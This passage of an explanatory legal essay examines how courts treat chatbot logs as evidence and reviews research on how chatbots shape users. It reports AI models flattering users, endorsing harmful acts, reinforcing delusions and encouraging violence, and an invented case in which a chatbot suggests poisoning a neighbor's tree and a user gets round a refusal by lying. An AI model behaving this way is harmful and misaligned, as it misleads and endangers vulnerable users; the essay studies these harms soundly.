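Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The hearsay rule excludes such statements mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them in front of the jury. But under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. The concern about cross-examination doesn't apply there, because a party doesn't need to cross-examine himself.

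Prosecutors can therefore use all three prompts against Frank if the jury could find that he typed them. The prompts don't have to be confessions or have seemed harmful when he wrote them. This is why lawyers spend little time on hearsay when the government offers a defendant's own prompts.

The drain-plug question probably wouldn't be hearsay anyway. Rule 801 defines a statement as something that a person intended as an assertion, and someone who sincerely asks for information normally isn't asserting anything. But some questions do contain an assertion, such as "Why did Victor's boat sink after I took out the plug?" That question includes a confession, and a judge shouldn't ignore it just because it's phrased as part of a question.

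The distinction matters more if Joan typed the question. Frank might offer it to suggest that she sank the boat, but he couldn't rely on Rule 801(d)(2), because Joan is not the opposing party. He could argue that the question asserts nothing and only shows her interest in drain plugs.

If Joan testifies, her other chats are more useful than they would have been a year ago. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) approved an amendment to Rule 801 that took effect on December 1, 2026. Previously, a jury could generally treat a witness's inconsistent earlier statement as evidence of the facts she stated only if she had made it under oath at a proceeding. Otherwise, lawyers could use it only to attack her credibility. The amendment removes the oath requirement. If Joan told the chatbot that Frank had gone to the lake on Saturday but testifies that he stayed home, the jury may treat her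 chat as evidence that he went.

### State of mind and the Hillmon letters

Rule 803(3) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for people's statements about what they themselves are feeling or planning at the time. It draws on *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892).

Sallie Hillmon said that a dead man was her husband, John, and claimed $25,000 from three companies that had insured his life. The companies said that the dead man was Frederick Walters, and that John Hillmon had killed him to fake his own death. They offered letters in which Walters told his sister and his fiancée that he expected to leave Wichita with a man named Hillmon. The Supreme Court held that the letters were admissible as evidence of what Walters intended. That intention made it more likely that he had gone, and that Hillmon had gone with him.

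If Victor told a chatbot on Friday, "I'm taking Frank out on the boat tomorrow," prosecutors could use the message to show that Victor planned to go out. It is less clear whether they could use it to show that Frank joined him. When Congress considered the hearsay exception for statements of intent, a House committee wrote that such statements should prove only the future conduct of the person who made them. Not all courts have followed that view, and some allow the wider inference if other evidence supports it.

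The exception doesn't cover most statements about the past. If Victor had typed "Frank threatened me last week and I'm scared," the exception would cover "I'm scared," which describes a present feeling, but not the statement about the threat, which reports a memory. Without this limit, a party could present almost any account of past events as a statement of what the writer believed when writing it.

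*Hillmon* also shows the risk of relying on written plans. The law professor Marianne Wesson, who spent years investigating the case, concluded that the dead man was probably Hillmon after all. A letter or prompt can be admissible as evidence of a plan even if the writer never carried it out or was lying about it.

### Why a defendant's helpful messages are harder to use

Frank wants the jury to read "I only want to talk to him." If prosecutors leave out the whole message and the completeness rule doesn't bring it in, he needs another way around the hearsay rule. The rule that admits his words when prosecutors offer them doesn't apply when he offers them himself. If it did, a defendant could write innocent explanations for himself and show them to the jury without facing questions.

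His best argument is that the message states his intention on Thursday and so fits Rule 803(3). Some judges resist this when the writer had time to invent a story. Others follow Judge Henry Friendly's opinion for an appeals court in *United States v. DiMaria* (1984). When FBI agents approached DiMaria near a load of stolen cigarettes, he said he had come only to get some cigarettes cheaply. Friendly held that the remark fell within Rule 803(3) and that the jury should decide whether it was true. Friendly's view fits the wording of the rule, which doesn't require the judge to find the statement sincere.

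Whether the exception applies depends on when Frank wrote the message. If he typed on Sunday that he had gone to the lake only to talk, he would be describing a past intention, and the exception wouldn't apply. He could testify instead, but then prosecutors could cross-examine him about everything else in the log.

If Frank testifies, that can also make an earlier message admissible. If prosecutors suggest that he invented his explanation for use at trial, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) lets him answer with a consistent statement he made before he had a reason to lie. The Thursday message might qualify, since Victor was still alive when Frank sent it. Prosecutors would respond that Frank already had a reason to lie on Thursday because he was planning the murder.

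### The chatbot's words

The definition of hearsay refers to a statement by "a person," and a chatbot is not one. American courts reached a similar conclusion about simpler software before chatbots became common. *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) involved a Google Earth image with a digital pin marking where agents had arrested a man near the Mexican border. The appeals court held that a pin placed by a person would be hearsay, but one placed automatically by the program was not.

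Furman likewise writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The output may still be unreliable, which is a separate problem.

A chatbot may also repeat what a person told it. internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* argues that such output may still count as a statement if it merely reorganizes someone's factual claims. That seems right, since otherwise a party could get around the hearsay rule by asking a chatbot to summarize what someone said. For example, if Joan told the chatbot that Frank had slashed the tires, the chatbot's repetition shouldn't make her accusation admissible against him.

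In September 2026, Mealey's' *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge had rejected a translation of a text message in a Florida contract dispute. The translator had relied on AI and had sent the message himself. His personal interest makes the case a poor test of whether an independent translator could use the same tool.

Lawyers often do not need to prove that a chatbot's replies were true, so they can avoid the question of whether a chatbot makes statements. The warning about drowning is useful to prosecutors because of its effect on Frank. If he read it, he knew of a danger, and that would matter even if the physics in it was wrong. The ChatGPT guidance that a gaming executive followed in breaching the Delaware acquisition agreement can matter in the same way, whether or not it was good advice.

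Prosecutors still need evidence that Frank saw the warning. A reply from him such as "Less than an hour? Even a fiberglass one?" would be excellent proof. His next message is about driving to the lake, which suggests that he was still using the app but doesn't show that he read to the end of the answer. The chatbot's replies can also be admitted as context. Its comment that the user seemed to want Victor to suffer might help explain why Frank later wrote that he only wanted to talk.

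Prosecutors may also want to treat that comment as Frank's own admission. Rule 801(d)(2)(B) lets them use another speaker's statement against a party who adopted it. Silence can count as adoption if the party heard and understood the statement and would naturally have denied it if it were false. If Victor's sister had said to Frank's face, "You want him to suffer," and he had changed the subject, a jury might find that significant.

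The argument is much weaker with a chatbot. People skim its replies, ignore parts that don't interest them, and have little social reason to correct software that has misunderstood them. Frank's move to a question about boats might mean that he accepted the comment or that he never read it. A judge should want an affirmative sign, such as "Exactly," before treating a chatbot's words as the user's own. It would be stronger evidence if Frank had copied the words into an email under his own name.

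### Relevance, prejudice and the jury's instructions

Relevance is easy to establish. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. A question about drain plugs is clearly relevant if a boat sinks two days later with its plug missing. Frank's hatred of Victor is also relevant because it supports a motive.

Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence only if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweighs its value, so the rule favors admission. Frank can't keep out the drain-plug question merely because it hurts his case, since good evidence normally hurts the other side. Prejudice is unfair when it encourages jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as disgust.

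Chat logs contain a lot of material that could have this effect. Suppose Frank had also asked for help hiding an affair and for a gruesome story about a shipwreck. The affair would lower the jury's opinion of him without explaining why Victor's boat sank. Jurors might take the story literally, which is also the concern with Skinner's rap lyrics and the images the judge excluded in the Palisades case. The story would have more value as evidence if a man in it removed a drain plug.

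Rule 404(b) applies to the slashed tires. It bars evidence of another wrong to show that a person has a certain character and acted in keeping with it. Prosecutors can't argue that Frank once slashed a boss's tires, so he is vengeful and therefore sank Victor's boat. They can use an earlier act for another purpose, such as proving intent, knowledge or the absence of an accident. If Frank had once sunk a rival's boat by removing its plug, he would find it hard to claim that he didn't know what would happen to Victor's. The tire slashing has no similar use, so a judge should exclude it.

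It is less clear how Rule 404(b) applies to things a user only asked or imagined. An old question about poisons isn't obviously a "wrong" or an "act," although a prosecutor could use it to make Frank look like the kind of person who kills. Judges can address that risk under Rule 403 without deciding whether Rule 404(b) applies.

When evidence is admissible for only one purpose, Rule 105 requires the judge to tell the jury so if a party asks. In Frank's trial, the judge might instruct jurors to consider the chatbot's warning only in deciding what Frank knew, not as proof of how quickly boats sink. Judge Anne Hwang gave this kind of instruction when she cautioned the first Palisades jury about the ChatGPT records.

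Courts generally assume that jurors follow these instructions. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that practicing lawyers knew this assumption to be "unmitigated fiction." He probably went too far, but it is hard for a juror to read that a man hates the victim and think only about motive. Leaving out a message is safer when the prosecution can prove the same point without it.

### Whether proposed Rule 707 would reach chat logs

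Furman's committee has also proposed a Rule 707, which would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. If the output would count as expert opinion had it come from a person, the party would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as an expert must. One of the committee's examples is a facial recognition match presented by a technician who only ran the software.

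The first published version of the rule covered "machine-generated" evidence, which many critics considered too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule to refer to "artificial intelligence," partly to clarify that it doesn't cover emails or data extracted from cellphones. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works.

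The committee then decided not to seek comments on the redraft until it had heard from technology experts. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, so the rule may never take effect.

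Even if the rule takes effect, it would rarely apply to chat logs. Frank's prompts are his own words, and prosecutors would offer the chatbot's warning to show what he knew, not as an expert opinion about boats. The rule would apply if they used the warning to prove how quickly Victor's boat sank, but a marine engineer would be a better witness on that question.

Rule 707 could matter more for an AI analysis of a log than for the log itself. Suppose investigators fed thousands of Frank's messages into an AI tool and offered its conclusion that he had become obsessed with Victor. A psychologist would have to testify as an expert to give that opinion, so under Rule 707 prosecutors would have to show that the tool's methods were reliable. That would be difficult, and the defense could insist that the jury read the messages instead.

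### England and civil-law courts

In English criminal cases, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 treats a statement as hearsay only if the person who made it was at least partly trying to convince someone else that it was true, or to cause "a machine to operate" as though it were true. English judges have treated a private diary as not hearsay because its author wasn't trying to convince anybody. A chatbot is a machine, so a prompt that supplies facts to get an answer might be hearsay even though the same sentence in a diary would not be.

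This would seldom help Frank keep his damaging messages out, because English law separately admits a defendant's confession, and it counts any statement partly against his interest as a confession. If prosecutors relied on part of such a statement, the jury would normally hear the helpful parts too. English judges can also admit other hearsay in the interests of justice, which would give Frank another argument for the message about talking to Victor. The 2003 act is useful for the slashed tires, because when a machine's output depends on information from a person, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate.

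Courts in France and Germany generally have no equivalent of the American hearsay rule. Judges evaluate evidence freely and, in serious cases, often sit with lay members of the public. These courts would be more likely than American courts to read the entire log and then decide how much weight each part deserves. German courts prefer questioning a witness directly to reading an earlier statement, but they have no general rule against messages that help the defendant who wrote them.

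Courts that evaluate evidence freely can still exclude some of it. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice barred the use of words that a murder suspect had spoken to himself in a car that police had bugged. The judges considered such thinking aloud part of a core of private life that the state may not use as evidence. Written thoughts get less certain protection. In 1989, the Federal Constitutional Court split evenly over whether a murder defendant's private notes could be used against him, so his conviction stood. A chatbot log is harder to protect than either the recording or the notes because the user writes his thoughts down and sends them to a company, even if he feels that he is thinking aloud.

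## How a chatbot shapes what its user writes

The rules of evidence determine whether jurors may read a chat log, but they give jurors little help in judging how much the chatbot shaped what the user wrote. A user may write something he doesn't mean because the conversation led him to it, or he may mean it only because the chatbot helped convince him. Words he didn't mean are poor evidence of intent. But if the chatbot talked him into a plan, he still has that plan, and criminal law is mostly concerned with what a person intended, not where he got the idea.

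### How training produces agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. The usual explanation is that companies train models partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a scoring model that predicts which answers people will like, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If people tend to prefer answers that take their side, agreeing with the user slightly raises an answer's score.

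Training can turn that bonus into a large change in behavior. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how firmly the developers hold the model to its earlier behavior. Suppose a user asks whether he was right to threaten his landlord, and before training the model would have said yes half the time. If "yes" scores only 0.2 higher than "no" and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a yes by e², or about 7.4, so the model then says yes about 88% of the time.

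*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that earlier studies found some kinds of sycophancy grow after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but didn't establish whether the cause was the scores given to responses, the adjustment of the model to those scores, or both. It proposes changing the training so that agreement can't rise, while keeping the model as close as possible to the normally trained one.

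Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was wrong, and chose 2,000 posts in which the voters had blamed the writer. The models still found the writer not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also gave the models statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

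They then tested the effect on people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterward, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies as better, and RLHF rewards replies that get higher ratings.

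This is some of the best evidence that chatbots change what people think, because participants were randomly assigned to a model and the conflicts were real. But the researchers deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts and asked for opinions right after the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another experiment, with 1,099 people, in which one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more. Both results can be true, since people may grow surer of their own conduct without thinking worse of anyone else. Neither result comes close to showing that flattery makes people commit crimes.

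The effect would probably look modest in a log. A user might write "maybe I overreacted" in his first prompt and "I had every right" after ten supportive replies. The first message is better evidence of what he thought before the chatbot replied, though prosecutors will want to quote the later one.

### Offers, follow-up questions and scripts

Chatbots often end a reply with a question or an offer to do more. If the user types "yes," the log records him agreeing to an idea he never put into words.

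*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs held 391,562 messages. Of those the researchers could match to a model, most came from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbots summarized what the user had just written in 36.3% of their messages, and often also told the user that the idea was unique or had grand implications. When one user remarked that an AI's inability to feel stillness might count against its being sentient, the chatbot offered to explore this as "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy."

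The same habit is more troubling when the subject is a grievance. A user who complains about his brother may get back a tidy account of years of deliberate mistreatment and an offer to plan a response. If he answers "exactly, go on," a reader of the log could easily attribute the whole account to him.

Some users take a chatbot's wording as well as its ideas. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one pattern, people had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. They asked "what should I say" and received exact wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours." Many appeared to send the texts with little or no change. Some users later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote "it wasn't me."

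A chatbot's influence on wording also matters for evidence outside the log. If a chatbot chose every word of a man's cold, calculated text to a former girlfriend, the tone may reveal little about his mood. The text is still evidence of what he wanted her to read, because he decided to send it. Nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot's offer or script gives a user a criminal idea that he didn't already have.

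Chatbots can also draw out confidences by appearing to share their own. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental work in which a chatbot's disclosures about itself led people to reveal more on sensitive subjects. What a user reveals this way may be true, and even franker than what he would tell a friend, but a user who enjoys the intimacy may also exaggerate to prolong it.

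### Escalation over long conversations

A long conversation can gradually become more extreme. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, looked for this in nine chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They had an AI model play 30 user profiles, each combining a vulnerability, such as depression or mania, with an aim, such as getting approval for something risky. For each profile, the model held three conversations of up to ten turns with each chatbot, 810 in total. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior.

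The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for the mania and psychosis profiles. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. The researchers then went back to the first reply in a conversation that had scored 7 or more and changed a single message. Making the user's preceding message calmer made the chatbot's reply less concerning. Replacing the chatbot's reply with a safer one lowered the scores of its replies over the next five turns by about 0.4 points.

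The audit is good evidence about chatbots, but it does not show any effect on people. The user was software instructed to provoke a safety failure, and a conversation ended early if the software succeeded. Clinicians who read samples of the exchanges found most of them realistic. That is reassuring about the individual messages, but a real person might have typed something different next.

The same limit applies more strongly to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built 2,160 scenarios from 18 real cases, some of which involved homicide, and ran them through four models. Of the replies that an AI judge classified, it rated 37% as making the situation worse. But the researchers wrote the simulated users' messages to follow the stages of a worsening illness, so the study can't show whether a reply would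 have made a real person worse. The judge also scored each reply without seeing the earlier conversation.

A better test uses what real people wrote. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages from the logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply to each. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, and GPT-4o, run again on the same passages, did so in 50.3%. The rate in the original replies was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those passages because they were bad, so the rerun is the fairer comparison.

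They also tested the effect of giving the model more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Longer histories also increased delusional content but had no clear effect on flattery. The users were real but never saw the new replies, so this study too measures how models behave, not how they affect people.

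These results suggest that typing the defendant's question into a new chat with the current version of a chatbot is a poor way for a lawyer to find out how the chatbot would have responded to him. The version he used may have been much more agreeable and may have been drawing on hundreds of earlier messages. A fair test would use the same model and the full chat history, if the company still runs that model.

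### Role-play and fiction

A user can ask a chatbot to play one character and then write in the first person as another. Lines from such a scene may look like threats or confessions to someone who hasn't seen the request that started it. The longest conversation in the logs of the 19 harmed users had 5,067 messages, so a request near the beginning could come thousands of messages before the line police are investigating.

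Writing that begins as fiction can also become sincere. One of those users was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play a recurring character. The user became attached to the character and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it wrote love letters. There may be no single message that marks the change, and the user may not know when it happened either.

Software cannot yet safely sort fiction from fact. In the study of the harmed users, Moore and colleagues had an AI model label each message, using the three messages before it as context. They revised their method many times to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements. The model marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but when two of the researchers read all of them, they confirmed only 82. If police relied on a tool with the same error rate, nearly four in ten of the messages it marked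 as violent would be false alarms.

Some people ask for "a story" about a crime because the chatbot has just refused to give them instructions. If a user adds a fictional frame only after a refusal and drops it once the chatbot answers, the frame is much weaker evidence that they wanted fiction than one that was there from the start.

### Memory features

Memory features can make a chatbot more agreeable by giving it information about the user to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information about each student. A memory profile, a summary of what the user had revealed, was associated with a 45% rise in overly agreeable answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33%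 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% from GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with simply giving a model the whole chat history. The memory systems made five models more sycophantic than the full history did, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to remember. This is plausibly because condensing a conversation removes its qualifications. For example, "I'm furious with my brother today, though he did apologize" may become "User is angry at brother."

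That entry could bring the brother into conversations about other subjects. If the user asks for help planning a family dinner, the chatbot may suggest seating the two men apart, and the user may answer with another complaint. A prosecutor could count this as a further day of hostility, but the count should include only days when the user brought up his brother unprompted. Neither study measured how often a remembered theme returns in this way, so a lawyer who wants to argue that the chatbot prompted a complaint needs the memory entries from the relevant dates.

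### Reinforcement of delusions

The logs of the 19 harmed users also allow a rough test of who was influencing whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reported that the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. These percentages don't show who influenced whom, because a chatbot may be repeating what the user already believes.

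The researchers therefore looked at the order of the messages. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect then fades. The model estimates the effect of the user's messages on the chatbot's, of the chatbot's on the user's, and of each side's messages on its own later ones. It fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's effect on the user.

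The users tended to cause sudden jumps in delusion, and the chatbots kept it going. The user's influence on the chatbot started at 5.68 on the model's scale, against 1.25 for the chatbot's influence on the user, but it halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user took about 0.8 of a turn to halve, and after roughly two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages influenced its own later ones for longer still, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns. Averaged over whole conversations, this was the strongest influence.

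Mehta and colleagues call this statistical dependence, not proof of cause. A week without sleep, for example, could make both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies stranger. Most participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the results may not apply to other users. An experiment would give stronger evidence of cause, but it would mean deliberately encouraging delusions in vulnerable people.

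Chatbots sometimes encouraged violent thoughts as well. In the 82 confirmed cases, the chatbot discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged the user 33.3% of the time, although one passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge after that, "do it with her beside you." The user wrote that he wanted to kill people at the company, but the chatbot introduced the idea of the couple taking revenge together, so it would be unfair to quote that idea as his plan.

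### Leading questions and false memories

Courts have long worried that one speaker can shape what another says. American judges generally don't let lawyers ask their own witnesses leading questions, because a question that suggests an answer may elicit that answer even if it is false. In an experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "contacted" or "collided."

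Loftus also helped test whether a chatbot can give people false memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera near the place where the robbers "dropped off the car," although they had arrived on foot. Later, people who had answered on a form had false memories about an average of 21.6% of the five misleading points. The average was 26.8% for those questioned by a simple scripted chatbot, and 36.4% for those whose chatbot praised and elaborated on their wrong answers. A control group that got no misleading questions averaged 10.8%. A week later, the people who had used the praising chatbot still had as many false memories as before.

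The researchers had told that chatbot to agree with whatever people answered, and had written the misleading questions themselves. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do to a witness, but not what ordinary chatbots usually do. Later work has mostly moved from planted memories to measuring how much commercial models agree without such instructions, as Cheng and colleagues did, and to studying the logs of real users. The older result still matters when someone asks a chatbot to help him reconstruct an evening. If the chatbot suggests that he "must have been angry when he walked in," and he repeats this later, his account may include a feeling he never had.

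### Contaminated confessions, entrapment and *R v Hart*

An interrogator can contaminate a confession by revealing facts about the crime that the suspect then repeats. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied forty people who had confessed to crimes before DNA tests cleared them. Almost all of their confessions contained accurate details that supposedly only the criminal could have known. The most likely explanation is that the police revealed those details during questioning, often without meaning to.

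Canadian police face a related problem with "Mr. Big" operations, which Lutes describes in detail in *Hart Failure*. Officers pose as members of a criminal organization and befriend someone they suspect of murder. They pay him for jobs that he thinks are criminal. After a few months he meets the boss, Mr. Big, who presses him to confess, often by promising to get the murder case dropped.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Hart* (2014) concerned Nelson Hart, whose three-year-old twin daughters had drowned in Newfoundland in 2002. He was poor and isolated, and less than two months into the undercover operation he told the officers he loved them and they were like brothers. When Mr. Big asked about his daughters' deaths, Hart at first blamed an epileptic seizure. Mr. Big told him not to lie, and Hart then said he had killed the girls. His later reenactment for an officer didn't match that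 account.

Justice Michael Moldaver, writing for the majority, held that courts should presume such confessions inadmissible. The prosecution can overcome the presumption by showing that a confession's value as evidence probably outweighs the prejudice it causes, including the prejudice from jurors hearing that the defendant was eager to join a gang. To assess its value, the judge considers the pressure on the suspect, his personality and his mental health. The judge also looks for confirmation, such as a detail the police hadn't published or new evidence that the confession led them to. Separately, the defense can have the confession excluded by proving that the police abused their power. The court excluded Hart's confession, and prosecutors dropped the case.

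*Big is Back* (2014) recounts that in the companion case, *R v Mack*, the suspect told undercover officers why he had killed his roommate and where he had left the remains, which he had burned to ashes. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. An accurate fact that the listener didn't supply is much stronger evidence than a dramatic admission.

The presumption has not kept many confessions out. Lutes reviewed 42 rulings that applied *Hart* to undercover confessions and found that courts admitted Mr. Big confessions more often than they had before *Hart*. He faults the test for not dealing with police coercion. The rise could also come partly from police running more careful operations or prosecutors dropping their weakest cases.

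A chatbot resembles Mr. Big in some respects. Months of conversation with it can feel like a friendship, and a lonely user may write what he thinks will please it. But the part of *Hart* that restrains the police doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, because the state doesn't operate it. The user chose to open the app and could close it at any time. Nobody paid him, threatened him or needed a confession from him. This would change if police operated the chatbot.

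Entrapment is a defense only when the government planted the idea of the crime, so a defendant can't use it if the idea came from a company's chatbot. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years sending a Nebraska farmer mail from invented organizations before he ordered illegal sexual material. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he was inclined to buy it before the agents first contacted him. But *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes manipulation in law as inducing someone to do what he did not originally intend, and it mentions the chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to kill the Queen.

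Contamination also works differently with a chatbot, which normally has no access to the police file and so can't give a user the secret details of a crime that has already happened. If his prompts contain such details, they are powerful evidence against him. Before a crime, the chatbot may supply the details itself. A match between its suggestions and the later crime also counts against him, because it suggests that he followed them.

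Chat logs should not be presumed inadmissible. The questions about reliability in *Hart* are still worth asking, and a chat log makes some of them easier for a judge or jury to answer. A complete log preserves both sides of the conversation, so it shows who mentioned a detail first. Nobody could check this in the many police interviews and undercover conversations that went unrecorded.

### The case for taking users at their word

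Prosecutors have a strong counterargument because the user often raises the subject, and sycophancy can't explain an opening prompt. After Ryan Schaefer damaged the cars, he asked how much trouble he was in without any flattery leading him to ask. If Hisham Abugharbieh asked about putting a human in a garbage bag, as prosecutors allege, the important words were in his question. Even in the logs of deluded users, the strongest immediate influence was the user's on the chatbot.

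Users also persist when a chatbot disagrees or refuses, as one did in the Palisades case. A user who rephrases a request four times shows some determination and is resisting the chatbot's influence. His rephrased requests are probably better evidence of what he wants than anything he typed while the chatbot was agreeing with him.

Serious distortion seems to be rare. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Claude. The logs of harmed users can make it look more common than that. But the overall rate is limited evidence about a particular defendant, because the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and people whose logs end up in court are not a random sample of users.

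People may seek agreement because they have already made up their minds. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic AI over a neutral or a challenging one. A defendant who complains that the chatbot always agreed with him may have kept using it because it agreed.

Finally, a chatbot user usually has no audience to impress. Hart had a reason to boast, because he thought a confession would secure his place in the gang. Someone typing alone generally gains nothing by inventing a crime. But some users do treat the chatbot as an audience. All 19 of the harmed users expressed a personal bond with it, and a person can want the approval of a companion he believes is conscious.

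The prosecution seems right, as a starting point, that a user's words should count as his own unless something in the log suggests otherwise. The defense should have to point to the replies that changed what he wrote, not just complain that chatbots are sycophantic in general.

### Who raised it first

To separate the user's ideas from the chatbot's, an analyst can list each incriminating idea in the log and record who raised it first, whether the user restated it in his own words, and whether he held to it when the chatbot pushed back. "Yes" or "ok" doesn't count as a restatement. If the chatbot never pushed back, the last entry stays blank, because nothing tested how firmly he held the idea.

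The search for the first mention has to cover the whole account, including memory entries and deleted branches, because the user may have written the same idea months before the chatbot seemed to introduce it. Two people should do the marking separately. Mehta and colleagues found only moderate agreement when three people judged whether a user's message endorsed a delusion, and intent is unlikely to be easier to judge.

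In an invented case, Leo lives next to Grant, whose maple shades Leo's vegetable garden. In October the maple dies, and an expert finds poison in the trunk. Police charge Leo with criminal damage and find a chatbot conversation from August on his laptop.

Leo begins by writing that the tree has ruined his tomatoes and that he is sick of Grant. The chatbot replies that Grant clearly has no respect for him. It lists pruning, mediation and "dealing with the tree for good," and offers to explain any of them. Leo types, "What's the last one?" The chatbot answers that some people poison trees, that this is illegal without the owner's consent, and that a slow death would look like disease. It offers to draw up a schedule, and Leo types "ok."

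The chatbot uses its memory feature to propose the following week, when Leo will be feeding Grant's cat. Leo answers, "No, his sister's staying then. End of September, he's away again. How much do I need for a trunk two feet across?" The chatbot now refuses to help him damage a neighbor's tree and suggests talking to Grant. Leo writes, "Sorry, I meant it's my tree. How much?"

| Idea | Who raised it first | Restated in Leo's own words | Held to it after pushback |
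|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at Grant | Leo | Yes | |
| Grant has no respect for him | Chatbot | No | |
| Poisoning the maple | Chatbot | Yes, with the width of the trunk | Yes, with a lie about who owned it |
| Doing it while Grant is away | Chatbot | Yes, with a new date and a reason | |
| Making it look like disease | Chatbot | No | |

Leo's lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that the chatbot was the first to mention poison. That wouldn't help Leo much, because he adopted the idea. He measured or estimated the trunk, and he corrected the schedule with a fact about Grant's sister that the chatbot didn't have. His lie about owning the tree is the most damaging line in the log, because it shows that he still wanted the answer after a refusal and understood why ownership mattered.

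The remark about disease would make Leo look cunning, but he never repeated it or asked about it, so prosecutors shouldn't present it as his plan to hide the crime. His "ok" is also weak evidence, since he rejected the schedule as soon as he saw it.

If Leo had answered the refusal with "Fine, I'll talk to him," his lawyer could use the log in his defense. But Leo would still have asked how much poison he needed, and he could have changed his mind again before the end of September, so the jury would want to know whether he ever bought any.

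## Inferring intent from a log, with the Palisades fire trials as a test

Even when it is clear which ideas in a log came from the user, someone has to decide what they prove. Leo made this fairly easy by giving the width of the trunk and lying about who owned the tree. Most logs are harder to interpret, and following a routine can make readers slower to infer intent from an alarming sentence. Jonathan Rinderknecht's arson case is a good test of such a routine because two juries heard it less than five months apart. Ten of the twelve jurors at the first trial wanted to acquit him, but the second jury convicted him.

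### A routine for reading a log

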